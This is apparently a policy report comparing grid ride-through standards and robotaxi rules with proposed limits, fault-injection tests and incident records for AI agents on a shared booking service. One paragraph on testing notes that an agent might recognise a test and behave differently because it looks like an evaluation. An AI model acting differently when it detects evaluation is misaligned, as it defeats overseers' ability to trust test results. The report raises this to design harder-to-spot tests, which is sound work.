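Paragraph 6.1.2.3, on unreasonable disruption to traffic, appears to be the closest the rules come to a duty about fleet-wide effects. A British proposal clarifies that the paragraph permits normal behavior such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, even though other drivers have to adapt. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the parallel global technical regulation, listed this duty among the expected behaviors of an automated vehicle. The duty concerns how a vehicle drives and does not limit how many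 cars may stop at once. If 100 cars each stop for an acceptable reason, each could comply even if together they block a district.

The regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables automated driving until someone lifts the order. A British paper lists remote termination among the reasons a car may need to reach a mitigated risk condition, so an order to a whole fleet could make every car look for a place to stop at the same time. Britain has also suggested considering requirements for how cars behave when expected remote support does not arrive. Such requirements would address the waiting cars in San Francisco, and the stoppage in Wuhan if a lost connection caused it. The group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

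## How to test agents and investigate disturbances

The next disturbance may be months away, so the booking service needs some evidence beforehand that agents will behave as its draft limits and clauses specify. Grid companies rely on three kinds of evidence: laboratory tests of a device, computer simulations of a whole plant and its network, and recordings of real disturbances.

A laboratory test shows how the real hardware responds, but it usually leaves out the rest of the plant, such as the central controllers that held back inverters' output after the Canyon 2 fire. A simulation can include the controller, the network and faults too dangerous to stage, but it represents them only as its builders understood them. A recording of a real disturbance shows how the whole plant responded, but it comes too late to prevent the damage from that disturbance.

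### Plants that passed their studies

Since 2016, inverter-based plants have unexpectedly cut more than 15,000 MW of output in a series of major disturbances. NERC's May 2025 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, states that planning studies had not predicted these events. NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies.

One reason was that the models did not match the plants. That April, NERC (2025) compared the settings that owners reported for 150 plants with the model files they had submitted. The two matched in 87% of cases on whether a plant adjusts its output when frequency changes, but in only about 40% on how strongly it does so. Some mismatches may be errors in what the owners reported, because many owners did not have their settings at hand and several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the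 form.

Even a carefully built model leaves things out. At the meeting on PRC-029-1 that ESIG summarized, a consultant who evaluates plants said that manufacturers hard-code some protections in the software, where the owner may not see them. The models also rarely cover repeated voltage dips, which can strain mechanical parts. GE Vernova said that the simpler models it supplies for its wind turbines omit momentary cessation, which caused over a third of the Blue Cut loss. It has few laboratory results for its older turbines, so it relies heavily on simulations for them.

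Tests at the plant can mislead too. NERC warns in a set of slides that testing a plant with small disturbances does not validate its model, presumably because many protections act only in large ones. A plant may also change after it passes. In its May alert, NERC asks owners to check that firmware updates have not reset control settings to factory defaults.

Field data reveal causes of failure that an electrical model would probably miss. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), each ride-through failure in Texas in 2025 involved less than 500 MW. Individual wind turbines commonly tripped for various reasons, including vibration sensors and failed backup power supplies. Incorrect frequency readings during faults, the main problem in the Blue Cut fire, still made plant controllers interfere with turbines and inverters.

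NERC has since written a standard, MOD-033-3, that requires a comparison of system models with actual behavior during disturbances, according to *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* by MRO, a regional reliability body. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) reports that NERC sent the standard to FERC in November 2025.

### What plants must record and explain

PRC-029-1 requires owners to keep design evidence, such as simulations and protection settings, and recordings of how the plant behaved in actual disturbances. NERC classes failure to design a plant properly as a lower-severity violation and failure to ride through a real disturbance as a severe one, which a convincing simulation does not excuse.

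A companion standard, PRC-028-1, specifies the recordings. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) traces it to the investigations of the Blue Cut, Canyon 2 and Odessa disturbances, which had called for recorders at wind and solar plants. NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, the standard itself, requires three sorts of data:

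- An event log holds the positions of circuit breakers. Each time an inverter or turbine trips or rides through a disturbance, the log also holds its fault codes, alarms and ride-through status. Older units have to log these only if they can.
- A fault record holds voltage, current and power at 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 a second. It lasts at least two seconds and starts at least two cycles before the event that triggered it.
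- A continuous record holds voltage, current, power and frequency at least 60 times a second.

Most clocks must be within one millisecond of universal time, but those in the inverters and turbines may be off by 100 milliseconds. That is six cycles, longer than the first Blue Cut fault lasted, so the inverters' logs alone may not show which inverter tripped first. The owner must keep the data retrievable for 20 days and supply them within 15 days of a request. If a recorder breaks, the owner must repair it or submit a repair plan within 90 days.

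PRC-030-1 then requires the owner to explain what happened. It took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Certrec's *IBR Compliance Roadmap*. Under NERC's *Unexpected Inverter-Based Resource Event Mitigation*, it applies when a plant loses all its output, or when its output changes within four seconds by at least 20 MW and at least 10% of its rated capacity. Changes caused by weather, instructions from the grid operator or planned work don't count. The owner has 90 days to find the root cause, document how the plant rode through the disturbance, and determine whether the same cause affects its other plants. If something needs fixing, the owner has another 60 days to produce a corrective plan or a technical justification for not acting.

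Only the owner has this duty, because the owner can change the equipment. NERC's *Technical Rationale PRC-030-1* (2024) explains that also naming the plant's operator would have made it less clear who was accountable.

The trigger applies to each plant separately, so it can miss a correlated response. If one fault makes 40 plants lose 19 MW each, the grid loses 760 MW but no plant reaches the threshold. Grid operators can still request an analysis, but they have to ask for the data within 20 days because it may be gone after that.

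### A test plan for agents

The booking service could test agents in four stages, starting with one simulated customer and ending on the live service. Like the draft limits, this plan is an illustration that nobody has tried. The first three stages use the event the draft requires every agent to survive (90 seconds of complete failure, then five minutes at 60%).

At each stage, testers measure the fraction of agents that leave early, the load they add, the time they take to recover and how spread out their return times are.

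| Stage | Set-up | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A simulated service with injected faults | The agent leaves early, exceeds its cap on requests, returns without a random delay, or needs more than ten minutes to regain its normal rate |
| 400 copies | All copies experience the same fault at once | More than four leave early, they send over 240 requests a minute at a 60% success rate, over 40 return within ten seconds, or any needs more than ten minutes |
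| 1,000 mixed agents | Agents from every company, in their real proportions | A second group leaves because the first did, the rival receives more than 300 extra requests a minute, returning agents push the success rate below 95% again, or recovery takes more than ten minutes |
| Live drill | The real service rejects half of requests for 30 seconds | Any agent leaves early, requests exceed the cap, the success rate is below 95% two minutes after the drill, or paused agents return together |

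Most of these figures follow from the draft clauses. At a 60% success rate, the cap allows 400 agents 240 requests a minute. If they return at random over four minutes, about 17 should return in any ten seconds, so 40 would be a clear sign of bunching. The ten minutes for recovery begin when the success rate is back at 95% and cover one minute of waiting, up to four of random delay and five of gradual acceleration.

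To test a single agent, testers can put a program between it and the service to cause faults deliberately, a technique called fault injection. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes such a program for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its mix of faults is based on incidents from 1,774 software repositories, and each fault can be permanent, transient or intermittent. Testing an agent's reflexes, such as retrying, requires this variety because a retry can fix a transient fault but not a permanent one. The paper concludes that larger models are not more fault-tolerant.

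Testing agents by injecting faults is a recent practice. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) subjects agents to timeouts, rate limits and changes in data format. Of the six earlier benchmarks it includes for comparison, only one injected faults, and only partially.

*FailureAtlas*, which Pandey and Singh published in July 2026, supplies some ready-made test cases. It describes five faults and provides scripts that reproduce three of them. One script reproduces the retry storm, first with fixed retry intervals and then with intervals that grow and are partly random. In another, a proxy merges two instructions into one unusable string, and no error appears until the agent's next turn. The proxy reports success throughout, so a tester who counts only error messages would miss the fault.

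Tests therefore need to check the result, such as whether the customer has exactly one paid seat on the right train, because an agent might avoid paying twice and still leave the booking unfinished. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' actions, makes this distinction in its title. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

A fault without a script would test how an agent handles conflicting information. For example, a proxy fails to lower its count of requests in progress after upstream errors, and eventually rejects every request although none are running. The agent's own requests all fail while the service publishes a success rate of 99%.

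To test many copies of an agent together, testers should run the disturbance twice. In the first run, the simulated service follows a fixed script whatever the agents do, much as engineers feed preset voltages into a model of a solar plant. In the second run, the success rate depends on the agents' load. For this run, the simulated service should have only 40% of the real one's capacity, or 600 requests a minute, because 400 copies would not strain it at full capacity.

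The difference between the runs measures the feedback that cannot be measured from past outages. Suppose the disturbance is severe enough that the rules let agents leave, and 12.5% leave in the first run and 25% in the second. The multiplier is then 2, so *a* is 0.4 in the earlier threshold model.

**A mix of models and owners.** Research on groups of agents mostly concerns teams that share a task. *MA-Mesh* (2026) shuts down agents, corrupts their instructions and disrupts their inputs and outputs. Its combined scenario draws these faults independently for each agent. A test for cascades needs one fault to reach all agents at once, because independent faults would hide a correlated response. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares matched runs with and without a communication fault. The booking service could copy this method by repeating a test with only one company's agents replaced, to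 measure how much those agents affect the result.

**A live drill.** Software companies already cause controlled failures in working systems. Netflix pioneered this practice, called chaos engineering. In its first drill, the booking service could reject requests from only 200 agents and publish a separate success rate for them. That would test their reflexes without straining the service, and later drills could include more agents to test the feedback. The agent companies would know the week of the drill but not the hour. The service would choose a quiet period, extend all seat holds, exclude customers about to travel and keep someone ready to end the drill. A live drill can only be mild, so evidence about severe disturbances has to come from simulations and real incidents.

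### What 300 successful trials show

Suppose testers put an agent through 300 independent disturbances and it never leaves early. If its true rate of early departure were *p*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^300

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so testers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

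Now suppose they put 300 copies through one disturbance and none leaves. The copies have the same model and settings and face the same trigger, so their results are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies, a formula from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent trials they are worth:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between copies | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on early departures |
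|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 75 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for agents that leave during a disturbance, but it could be high. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the same Mistral model in two agents and measured how much the agents' failures overlapped. If each agent failed 10% of its tasks, that overlap would mean a correlation of about 0.94. At that correlation, testing 300 copies provides little more evidence than one trial.

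The average rate also doesn't show how many agents could leave at once. If 1,000 agents each leave 1% of the time independently, about ten leave in a typical disturbance. If they all act alike, all 1,000 leave in about one disturbance in a hundred, and none leave in the rest. To show that such a mass departure happens less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 different disturbances without one. They don't need to run every copy in each disturbance. Ten copies per disturbance, or 3,000 runs in total, would detect a response that all the copies share. The result would apply only to the kinds of disturbance that the testers sampled.

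### Why AI agents are harder to test than inverters

Testers have to vary the wording of error messages because an agent's model may react to alarming language, unlike an inverter, which responds to electrical measurements. The earlier conversation can also affect the agent's behavior, for example if the customer has been complaining about delays. Testing ten error messages with six conversations, and running each combination five times, takes 300 runs, but the repeats add less information than new combinations would.

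Few documented cases exist to guide these tests. Pandey and Singh included a category for failures in the model's behavior but left it empty, because they found no report that was specific and reproducible enough.

Updates are another problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. NERC's alert asks plant owners to verify changes, including firmware updates, before making them in the field. An agent company could rerun the first stage after every change and the second after a change of model, prompt or retry settings. But a model provider may change a model without telling the company. Pandey and Singh note that developers often discuss these unannounced changes. Running a fixed set of test cases every day would help detect them.

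An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. It might notice invented customer names, or an outage that always lasts exactly 90 seconds, and stay connected only because the situation looks like an evaluation. Replaying real disturbances with realistic customer requests and injecting faults outside the agent both make a test harder to recognize. Limits that the surrounding code enforces are less affected, because they apply whether or not the model recognizes the test.

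The best way to check the tests is to compare their results with how agents behave in real disturbances. If 1% of agents leave early in tests but 8% do so in a similar real disturbance, the tests are unreliable, whatever the reason for the difference.

### What an incident record should hold

An investigator needs to reconstruct what each agent knew, what it did and what made it do so. For the booking service, a useful record would hold:

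| Data | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The success rate the agent received, when it arrived, and the results of its own requests | Whether the agent acted on late or false information |
| The time, identifier and outcome of each request | How much load retries added |
| Each time it slowed, paused, switched, left or returned, and whether code, the model or a person decided this | Which reflex acted |
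| Versions of the model, prompt, code and settings | Which other agents may have the same problem |
| Seats held and payments in progress | What the agent kept others from using |

The agent's software should keep a rolling record, as a grid recorder does, so that it can save perhaps the ten minutes before a disturbance. Clocks accurate to one second would usually be enough, because the service publishes its success rate every five seconds, so agents will normally take several seconds to react to others' departures. The record should include any reason the model gave for leaving, but investigators should treat that reason only as a clue, since it may not be the actual cause.

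Existing tools can produce much of this. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that records each model call and each message between agents as a step in a trace. When testers inject a fault, the software marks the affected step, and they can rerun the same workflow with other faults without modifying the workflow itself. If companies recorded real incidents in the same format, they could turn each one into a test.

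A company might have to analyze any event in which 10% of its agents pause or leave within a minute. The service should also be able to demand an analysis, because ten companies could each lose 9% of their agents without reaching that threshold. PRC-030-1 allows 90 days for the analysis, which would be too long for agents because the company may have replaced the model by then. The company should save the records and the exact model version immediately, and 30 days for the analysis seems more reasonable. PRC-030-1 also requires owners to check their other plants. That check is worth extending to other companies, because their agents may use the same model or software library.

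### Records and trade secrets

A complete record may reveal a company's prompts, the design of its agents, and its customers' travel plans. It may also show attackers which conditions make agents leave. But if the company withholds everything, other companies cannot check its explanation or look for the same fault in their own agents.

The power industry has the same conflict. When someone at the ESIG meeting asked GE Vernova to share its PRC-029-1 evaluations with the whole industry, the company said it had to respect customer confidentiality but planned to publish a report on a group of turbines. As a compromise, PRC-029-1 says that owners who claim old hardware cannot meet the limits must send their evidence to the grid companies and planning bodies concerned, except for anything the manufacturer considers proprietary, which goes only to the enforcement authority.

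Agent companies could divide their records in a similar way. They would publish how many agents left, when, and the general cause. The booking service would receive the request logs and settings for its own disturbances. Only an independent investigator would see the prompts and full traces, with customers' names removed. The same investigator could run the mixed-agent tests, so competitors would not have to show each other their agents.

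A company could still label embarrassing facts as secrets, so the investigator should decide which secrecy claims are valid. Waymo first called its stoppage data confidential. The data showed outsiders how often its cars had stopped but revealed none of its software.

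## Whom the rule binds, what happens to existing agents and who enforces it

The draft limits, clauses and tests for the booking service have no force until someone can hold a company to them. Grid regulators had to decide who would be responsible for riding through disturbances, which plants were too small to include, what to do about plants built before the rule, and who could penalize violations.

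### Plant owners carry the duty

PRC-029-1 binds the companies that own solar, wind and battery plants. It puts no duty on manufacturers, although they write the software that controls when an inverter trips. This is partly because US law gives NERC and FERC authority over the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, and a company that only sells inverters is none of these. The plant owner has to use its purchase contract to get suitable equipment, and it is accountable to the regulator if the manufacturer makes a mistake.

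This makes clear which company is responsible, but that company may not understand its own equipment, as some owners' replies to NERC's 2025 request for settings showed.

The standard also has a size threshold. Besides the largest plants, NERC includes any plant that has, or contributes to, at least 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly the same as megawatts) of capacity connected at 60 kilovolts or more. Because of the words "contributes to", four solar arrays of 5 MVA each are all covered if they share a line built to carry their power to one connection point.

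Rooftop solar falls outside the standard because the threshold applies to capacity at a single connection point. This spares households a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves out small systems that can disconnect together. A hundred thousand 10 kW rooftop systems add up to 1,000 MW, and if they share a trip setting, the grid can lose them as suddenly as it can lose a large reactor.

### Two retrofits of small generators

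Germany had this problem with the solar systems that tripped at 50.2 hertz. Their combined capacity was several times the 3,000 MW of fast reserve that continental Europe keeps for sudden losses. The System Stability Ordinance of July 2012 made grid companies responsible for changing about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kilowatts, with the last deadline at the end of 2014. The estimated cost was 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per system. Electricity customers paid half through network charges and half through the surcharge that funded renewable energy.

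After the change, a system reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises. Systems that could not do this received different trip frequencies so they would no longer all disconnect at once. The program dealt only with high frequency, so in 2015 the government had to extend the ordinance to wind, biomass and other plants that would have disconnected together when the frequency fell.

In Britain the weak point was loss-of-mains protection, which disconnects a small generator when it seems to be cut off from the main grid. Many generators were set to trip if the frequency changed by more than 0.125 hertz per second or if the voltage wave jumped. On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a transmission line, and a large offshore wind farm and a gas-fired plant then lost output. Loss-of-mains protection disconnected roughly 500 MW of small generators, although none of them had been cut off from the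 grid. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers.

A program to change the settings, already in preparation, began that autumn. The grid operator and the local network companies paid owners to raise the limit to 1 hertz per second, sustained for half a second, and to remove the protection against jumps. Owners had until September 2022 to comply. The owners of the wind farm and the gas plant each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund run by Ofgem, the energy regulator. There was little to penalize in the case of the small generators, because their protection had worked as intended under the rules of the time.

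Much of the work in both countries was finding the owners and sending someone to each site. A company can update its AI agents over the network in an afternoon, so changing them should cost far less per unit. Finding everyone who runs such agents could still be difficult.

### Exemptions for older plants

Requirement R4 of PRC-029-1 lets an owner claim an exemption only for a plant in service by 1 October 2026, when the standard took effect. The owner has 12 months from that date to submit evidence. The owner must identify the piece of hardware that causes the problem, state which limits the plant cannot meet and what it can do instead, and describe any plans to fix the problem. The owner must also prove that no change to software or settings could remove the limitation.

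The exemption covers only the limits that the hardware cannot meet. It has no end date, but it lapses when the owner replaces the hardware, and the owner must report the replacement within 90 days. Under a footnote, the enforcement body accepts a claim once it has verified that the owner supplied all the required information. This checks only that the claim is complete, so a false claim may go undetected until an audit or a real disturbance.

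FERC approved the standard in July 2025. In Order 909, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), it gave NERC 12 months to specify what evidence an owner needs and to decide whether to accommodate plants connected through direct-current lines and projects still under development. A further report must assess how much the exemptions harm reliability. It is due 18 months after the period for claiming exemptions ends, in the spring of 2029, by which time any harm from too many exemptions will already affect the grid.

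The revision, PRC-029-2, contains NERC's answers. Under the proposed terms for unfinished projects, as explained by the compliance consultant Stradford (2026), a developer must have signed its connection agreement by 1 October 2026 and ordered the limiting hardware before 1 September 2025. The second date falls days after Order 909 took effect, so a developer who ordered unsuitable equipment after that date cannot claim to have been surprised. The revision passed its industry ballot in July 2026, but it needs FERC's approval before it binds anyone.

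Few AI agents would be exempt if the test were whether software could fix the problem. If a company says its agents cannot wait ten minutes before leaving, for example, it can change a setting so that they do. Some agents have physical limits, such as a delivery robot whose battery lasts 20 minutes or a car that cannot steer to the roadside after losing a sensor. Others run on software certified by a safety authority, and any change would require new certification. These cases deserve an exemption of the R4 kind, but it should also expire on a fixed date, because an owner who benefits from an exemption has little reason to replace anything.

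Everyone else needs only a deadline. Three months would probably be enough to change retry limits and timeouts and rerun the tests.

### How the grid grades and punishes violations

NERC grades a violation on two scales. The risk factor reflects how much it could harm the grid, and is "High" for failing to ride through and "Lower" for faulty exemption paperwork. The severity level reflects how badly the owner fell short. An exemption claim that arrives up to three months late is minor, and one that arrives more than a year late is severe.

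The two grades together guide the size of the fine. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but NERC's regional bodies close many minor cases without a fine if the owner fixes the problem. FERC oversees their work and can enforce the standards itself.

A cruder penalty is for the booking service to cut off a company that breaks the rules. Doing this during a disturbance would be self-defeating. If the largest company's agents left early and the service then barred all 400, it would turn a partial withdrawal into a complete one and strand any seats they held. The service should slow a misbehaving company during the disturbance and punish it afterwards, for instance by taking money from a deposit each company pays in advance.

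### Who could carry the duty for AI agents

An inverter's owner, its maker and the grid operator are usually easy to tell apart. With an AI agent, one company may develop the model, another may build the agent, a third may run it, and a customer may give it instructions, so each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | Duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the agents | Retry limits, fallbacks, and the code that allows an agent to leave | Keep the agents within the limits and answer for breaches |
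| The model developer | How the model reacts to errors, and when the model changes | Announce changes and keep old versions available to investigators |
| The shared service | Access, the published success rate and the seat holds | Publish accurate data and write the limits into its terms |
| A sector regulator | Legal penalties that reach many companies | Approve the limits, settle disputes and penalize the service if it breaks its own duties |

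The main duty should fall on the company that runs the agents, because it can change most of their reflexes and profits from their work. A model developer usually cannot see which timeout a customer has chosen, but it needs duties of its own because it can change the behavior of thousands of agents with one update.

This allocation fails when the person running the agent cannot change it. Suppose 200 people each use one copy of the same shopping assistant. None of them can edit its retry settings, and any threshold based on how many agents each person runs would exempt them all. The duty should fall on whoever sells the assistant. A threshold for the booking service could borrow NERC's "contributes to" wording and cover any company that runs at least 20 agents, plus any agent product with at least 20 copies in use on the service. The number 20 is only an example, and a real service would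 set its threshold by calculating how many identical agents it could lose or gain without trouble.

**Access terms** are the quickest way to impose these duties. The service already decides who may use its interface, and it could add the draft limits to its contract, much as Dominion did for new data centers. Its leverage depends on its customers lacking a better alternative. A service that earns 40% of its revenue from one company may not enforce the terms strictly against that company. Terms also don't cover an agent that browses the public website as a person would. And because they apply to one service at a time, nobody would be watching for a cascade that spreads from the booking service to its rival and then to the payment company both use.

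**Licensing** lets a public authority stop an operator altogether. It works best where operators are few and easy to find, as with robotaxis. Licensing everyone who connects an agent to a travel site would be impractical.

**Liability** makes the company pay for harm after the event. It is the weakest of the four here because the harm comes from many agents acting together. If 1,000 agents leave and the service collapses, the company behind any one of them can truthfully say that the service would have collapsed even if that agent had stayed. Most of the losses are also purely financial and fall on strangers, and common-law courts seldom award damages for such losses. Liability would still help in a case like Wuhan, where one company ran every car that stopped.

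**Standards** bind nobody on their own, but the other three can refer to them. IEEE 1547, for example, became binding on inverters through the electrical code. It is also a cautionary example, because it required small generators to trip.

The most workable combination for now is a shared technical standard that services write into their access terms, backed by a regulator only in sectors where a cascade would do serious harm. Those sectors probably include payments and power but not train tickets.

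### California's answer to the San Francisco stoppage

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether robotaxis are safe for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. Both have been active since Waymo's cars stopped in the December 2025 blackout, so the state is a good place to look for a rule about fleets.

The count of 1,593 stops came from the commission's early questions to Waymo. In May 2026, while considering Waymo's request to expand, commission staff also asked how the company would keep riders safe during "operational disruptions". According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo described its incident teams, its operational measures and its messages to riders. The staff found the answer responsive and approved the expansion on 14 August.

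San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco outage. The staff ruled the objection out of scope, because safe operation on the road is the DMV's responsibility and wider policy belongs in a separate proceeding. A proposed decision in that proceeding, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), followed on 4 September and covers exemptions from carrier rules, reinstatement of suspended permits, disclosure of where cars operate, airport trips and vehicles built without driver controls. It does not address how a fleet should behave in a blackout.

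That leaves the California DMV, which adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to describe how its cars respond when they leave the conditions they were designed for or lose their communication link. The manufacturer must also describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a system failure, including moving a safe distance from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". These requirements concern one car at a time, so a manufacturer could describe a sensible stop for each car without addressing what happens when 800 of them need help at once.

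Other parts of the rules cover fleets. From July 2026, an emergency official can send a manufacturer an electronic message that closes an area, and the manufacturer must tell its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. These area closures are the closest the rules come to coordinated fallback, but they don't limit how many cars may arrive in the neighboring streets at once, and an official has to notice the problem first.

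The rules also require reports of "vehicle immobilizations", including whether several of a manufacturer's cars were immobilized simultaneously. An investigator would want this information, but the definition of an immobilization undermines it. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilization as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, on the scene or remotely.

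Over 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Fewer than 64 would count under the new definition, and fewer still after excluding cars that had parked out of traffic. The typical failure that night, in which a car waited for a remote answer and then continued, would barely appear in the reports. Counting any stop in a lane that lasts longer than two minutes, as the commission does, would fix this.

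According to the same briefing, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the outage to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July, manufacturers have had to staff an emergency line that answers within 30 seconds. This rule reserves some human help for emergency workers, but it doesn't require manufacturers to have enough assistants to help the cars.

### The freeway ban and what it enforced

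The April rules also changed the DMV's penalties. Until then, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked streets in San Francisco in August 2023, the department had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now order a smaller fleet, fewer hours, a smaller area or fewer types of road, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A hearing must follow within 21 days if the company asks for one, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The company gets it lifted by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem.

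For traffic violations, police can issue a notice of noncompliance, a milder measure that carries no set penalty. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, says that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway, and that the effect depends on what happens with the information.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict road types to bar Waymo from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans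 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban applies to both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo also paused freeway trips in its other markets.

The ban shows that a regulator with graduated powers may use them within days. But it concerns cars that kept going when they should have stopped, and it limits where they may drive. None of California's measures regulates fleet-wide fallback. The DMV could partly address this by ordering a company to shrink its fleet when it has too few remote assistants for a blackout, but no rule specifies in advance how many it needs.

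The split in responsibility between the agencies has contributed to the problem. The commission asked about disruptions but treated road safety as the DMV's responsibility, while the DMV wrote its fallback rules for individual cars. In this process, neither agency addressed the substance of San Diego's question about blocked trolley tracks.

### No general rule for AI agents

No government or standards body appears to have adopted or drafted a rule requiring AI agents in general to stay connected during a disturbance. The closest rules cover particular machines or roles, such as driverless cars and market makers. The Texas ride-through rule applies to a data center's electrical load, not to the agents running inside it.

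General AI law mostly encourages the opposite. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk AI system, and mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make such a system robust. Both provisions are sensible, but neither addresses what happens to other users of a shared service when many systems stop or fail safe together.

### Objections to a mandate

One objection is that a mandate would come too early. Nobody has documented a full cascade among AI agents with separate owners, and wrong limits could do harm. NERC itself postponed ride-through limits for data centers.

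This is a good argument against fixing limits in law now, but not against collecting the evidence that would settle what those limits should be. Requiring large operators to keep records, disclose their retry and fallback settings to the services they use, and report mass withdrawals would cost little and would not commit anyone to a particular threshold. Waiting also has costs, as the German retrofit showed.

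Mandates may also favor large companies, since much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and record-keeping cost $100,000 a year, a company with 400 agents pays $250 per agent and a company with ten pays $10,000. A very large company also already has reasons to keep its agents connected, as in the earlier incentive example, so the duty would restrict it less than its smaller competitors. For both reasons, a dominant company might well lobby for the rule.

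Exempting every small company would protect competition, but the rule would then miss the companies with the strongest reason to leave. Reducing their cost of complying is better. The seller of an agent product could test it once for all its customers, and a company that used the product unchanged would not have to prove anything further. The service could also pay for the mixed-agent tests, since it gains most from them. Some cost would remain, so a formal rule is probably not worthwhile for a service with only a few dozen independent agents.

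The last worry is that a rule would freeze today's designs. IEEE 1547 gives some reason for this worry, since engineers took 15 years to reverse its requirement to disconnect. A rule that states what an agent must achieve and leaves the method to its builder reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Builders can still design to a published limit, as inverter makers did with the edge of the must-stay zone.

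A fixed review date would help more. NERC was already revising PRC-029-1 before the standard took effect, which suggests that revision is possible and that a first version will contain mistakes. The booking service could review its limits every six months, and each limit would lapse after two years unless someone renewed it. Two years is too short for a power plant that runs for 25 years, but few of the agents on the service would still be running the same model by then.

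## Where the comparison with the grid holds and where it fails

It is too early to tell whether PRC-029-1 works, because all the disturbances that investigators have analyzed happened before it took effect. But weaker measures have a ten-year record: voluntary guidance, a mandatory standard that covered only protection settings, and connection contracts.

### What guidance and contracts achieved

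Guidance almost completely stopped inverters from tripping on false frequency readings. The false readings behind most of the Blue Cut loss came from one manufacturer's inverters, although the affected plants used inverters from ten. According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), 97% of that manufacturer's inverters on the high-voltage grid had the corrected delay by October 2017, four months after NERC's alert. No inverter tripped for this reason during the Canyon 2 fire that month.

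The causes that replaced it involved more companies and were harder to remove. For example, most existing inverters used momentary cessation, so no single manufacturer could end it. CAISO, NERC and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) describes four more disturbances, in which plants cut their output after faults that the protection equipment had cleared normally. The last column compares each loss with the total solar, wind and battery output in the area at the time.

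| Date in 2024 | Area | Output lost | Plants | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | California | 1,046 MW | 28 | 8% |
| 12 May | PacifiCorp's eastern area | 532 MW | 8 | 26% |
| 20 May | California | 698 MW | 22 | 9% |
| 15 June | California | 934 MW | 37 | 5% |

The March 2024 loss was nearly as large as the one in the Blue Cut fire almost eight years earlier. But California had far more solar power by then, so the comparison doesn't prove that guidance achieved nothing. The national figures have the same problem. According to NERC, about two-thirds of the output lost in large disturbances since 2016 was lost from 2020 to 2024, but the number of plants that could fail was growing throughout.

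The causes of the four disturbances are more informative than the totals. In one, plants had already changed their settings after earlier faults, but a firmware update restored the old settings and the plants failed again. According to ERCOT's notes from a briefing on the disturbances, the cause was settings rather than equipment limits. Fewer than a third of the inverter settings that owners had reported to NERC made full use of what the equipment could withstand.

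WECC identified 77 western plants with such settings and in April 2024 began asking their owners to change them voluntarily. By October, 87% had replied, but replying didn't mean they had changed the settings. After the 2022 Odessa disturbance, one manufacturer had planned to update its inverters only for owners who asked. Guidance seems to work faster when one company can fix a fault for everyone than when each owner has to act.

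California's grid operator, CAISO, has also had ride-through terms in its connection contracts since 2019. It investigates failures and can send a breach-of-contract letter. But the terms do not apply to older plants, and CAISO, NERC and WECC do not report how many of the plants that failed in 2024 had signed them. The three Californian disturbances therefore cannot show whether the contracts worked.

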